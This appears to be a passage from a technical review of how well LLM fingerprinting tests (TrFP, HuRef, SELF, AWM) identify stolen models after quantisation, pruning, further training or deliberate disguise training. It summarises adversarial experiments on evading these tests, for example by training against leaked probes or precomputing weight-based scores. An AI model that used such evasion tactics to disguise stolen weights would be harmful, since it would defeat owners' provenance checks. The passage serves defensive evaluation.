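Very small models lose nearly all their capability when their weights are stored at 3 bits. *Bits or permutations?* (2026) tested models with 0.6 and 1.7 billion weights on four-option questions. At 8 bits they lost less than a percentage point, but at 3 bits they scored 25% and 27%, about what guessing would give. Further training at low precision can recover much of the loss. In *What Makes Low-Bit Quantization-Aware Training Work for Reasoning LLMs?* (2026), a 2-bit version of Qwen3-4B scored 5% on a mathematics test with a standard quantization method and 78% with this extra training.

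Quantisation did not hide the models' origin from most tests. TrFP recognised all three quantised models that Tang and colleagues tested. HuRef recognised two of them but gave OLMo-2-7B a score of 0.007, which the researchers do not explain. SELF's results look even better but are harder to trust, because the 4-bit and 8-bit copies of Llama 2 were both 0.0156 from the original, and the two copies of Qwen2.5-7B also had identical scores. Rounding to 4 bits should change the weights much more than rounding to 8, so the test may not have measured the rounded weights.

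### Pruning

Pruning can remove scattered weights or whole rows, columns and blocks. Scattered pruning is a poor disguise because the remaining weights stay where they were. The SELF paper reprints measurements in which three versions of Llama 2 pruned this way still had a direct similarity of about 0.96 to the original.

Structured pruning, which removes whole rows, columns or blocks, disguises a model better but tends to do more damage. *Revisiting the Effectiveness of LLM Pruning for Test-Time Scaling* (2026) found that removing just one or two blocks harmed reasoning much more than removing a similar share of scattered weights.

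*Output-aware Residual Stream Pruning for Large Language Models* (2026) reports results for SliceGPT, which removes rows and columns. Llama 3.2 3B averaged 60.6% on seven multiple-choice tests before pruning, 58.1% with 10% of its structure removed, 53.5% with 20% removed and 50.6% with 25% removed. Guessing would score about 32% on these tests, so at 25% the model had lost about a third of its advantage over guessing.

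SELF's developers used the same method on Llama 2 7B and measured perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely tokens a model is choosing between. At 25% pruning, perplexity on one collection of texts passed 60, a level the researchers consider unacceptable. The fingerprint's distance from the original was still below SELF's threshold of 24, so the test could still match the model to the original when it was no longer useful.

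Models that reason at length seem more fragile. *To Reason but Not to Stop* (2026) measured how often pruned versions of a DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen model still solved problems that the original had solved.

| Share pruned | Competition mathematics (AIME 2025) | Coding (LiveCodeBench) | Harder MATH-500 problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 72% | 81% | 89% |
| 50% | 56% | 38% | 68% |

Many of the failures occurred because the model didn't stop reasoning. At 50% pruning, this left 38% of the coding attempts without an answer. Heavier pruning makes small models useless. *OBC-Prune* (2026) reports that a model with 1.5 billion weights fell below 5% accuracy at 60–70% pruning with three of the four approaches tested.

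A thief with computing power to spare may not mind a moderate loss of capability. Song and Zheng (2026) found in *Rethinking LLM Pruning via Test-Time Scaling* that some heavily pruned models could solve as wide a range of problems as the originals if they had enough attempts. Their accuracy on the first attempt was lower, so extra running time could make up for part of the loss. Repeated attempts help most with problems whose answers are easy to check, such as code with tests.

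Direct comparison and HuRef often fail to detect lineage after structured pruning, but the newer tests usually succeed. Removing blocks hardly affected AWM. In Zeng and colleagues' results, a version of Llama 3 8B with fewer blocks scored 344 standard deviations above independent pairs, about the same as the lowest-scoring fine-tuned model.

### Long further training

Further training changes the weights without necessarily making the model worse, so the main expense is computing power. Meta made CodeLlama by training Llama 2 further to improve its programming, and the lower similarity between the two models was a side effect.

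By a common rule of thumb, training takes about six arithmetic operations per weight per token. For a model with 7 billion weights, CodeLlama's 500 billion tokens require

6 × 7×10⁹ × 5×10¹¹ = 2.1×10²² operations.

About a quarter of the training that Llama 2 7B originally received would take almost seven years on one chip that completes 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, or about two and a half days on 1,000 such chips. Training Qwen2.5-Coder-7B on its 5.5 trillion tokens would take one chip more than 70 years. Somebody who can afford that much computation could train a respectable small model from scratch and wouldn't need to steal one. This is less reassuring for the largest models, because their original training costs far more.

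Even after this much training, the better tests still detected the model's origin. AWM clearly separated Qwen2.5-Coder from independent models. SELF measured a distance of 21.0 from Qwen2.5-7B, just inside its threshold of 24, while the closest unrelated model was 44.9 away. Longer training might push a model past SELF's threshold.

Distillation avoids any link in the weights, but the thief has to pay to train the student model. SELF illustrates the difference with FuseLLM-7B, which started from Llama 2's weights and learned from the outputs of two other models. Its distance was 0.44 from Llama 2 but 45 and 56 from the other two, so the test showed no link to them.

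### Training a model to look unlike its source

All these models were changed for ordinary reasons, such as saving memory or learning to program. A thief who knows which test an examiner will use could train the model to fail it. The SELF paper reports an attempt at this on Llama 2 7B, made with full knowledge of the SELF test. The distance from the original stayed below 17, even after the training had badly damaged the model.

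They also tried to make Llama 2 pass for a relative of Qwen2.5-7B. The altered model was still about 53 away from Qwen2.5-7B and only 6 away from its real source, and its perplexity on one collection of texts reached 4,071. This shows that a crude attempt fails, but because the runs lasted no more than about 15 steps, it is little evidence of how a slower, more careful attempt would do.

Tang and colleagues ran a longer test against TrFP, using Falcon3-7B and Qwen3-1.7B. Their simulated attacker knew exactly how TrFP works but not which texts the examiner would use, so it used its own probes. Over 1,000 training steps, similarity on the attacker's probes fell rapidly towards −1, the lowest possible score, but similarity on the examiner's private probes stayed above the 0.5 threshold.

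The researchers repeated the test with increasing pressure on the models to look different. Similarity on the private probes fell a little further and then levelled off, while performance got worse. For Falcon3-7B, the last increase in pressure added almost no concealment but substantially reduced performance.

The gap between the two probe sets shows why an examiner should keep the probes private. A model can apparently learn to process 200 particular texts differently while processing most other texts much as before. If the probes leak, an extremely low score may still reveal the attempt to disguise the model. Unrelated models averaged 0.25 in Tang and colleagues' main test, so a score near −1 would be suspicious in itself.

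In this experiment, though, the private probes came from ToxiGen, a public collection that the paper also names as TrFP's default. An owner who used that default would give a thief a good idea of which probes to expect. Unpublished texts would be safer, and the owner would need new ones after revealing a set in a dispute. Depositing the probes with a trusted third party before anyone identifies a suspect would also stop a dishonest owner from picking ones that incriminate an innocent developer.

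Tests that examine only the weights, such as SELF and AWM, have no probes to keep secret, so a thief who knows the method and has the original model can calculate the score in advance and keep adjusting the stolen copy.

Tang and colleagues say that TrFP's robustness against stronger attacks still needs study. They used only two fairly small models and 1,000 steps of training, so their results can't establish how well TrFP would hold up against a thief with much more time and computing power.
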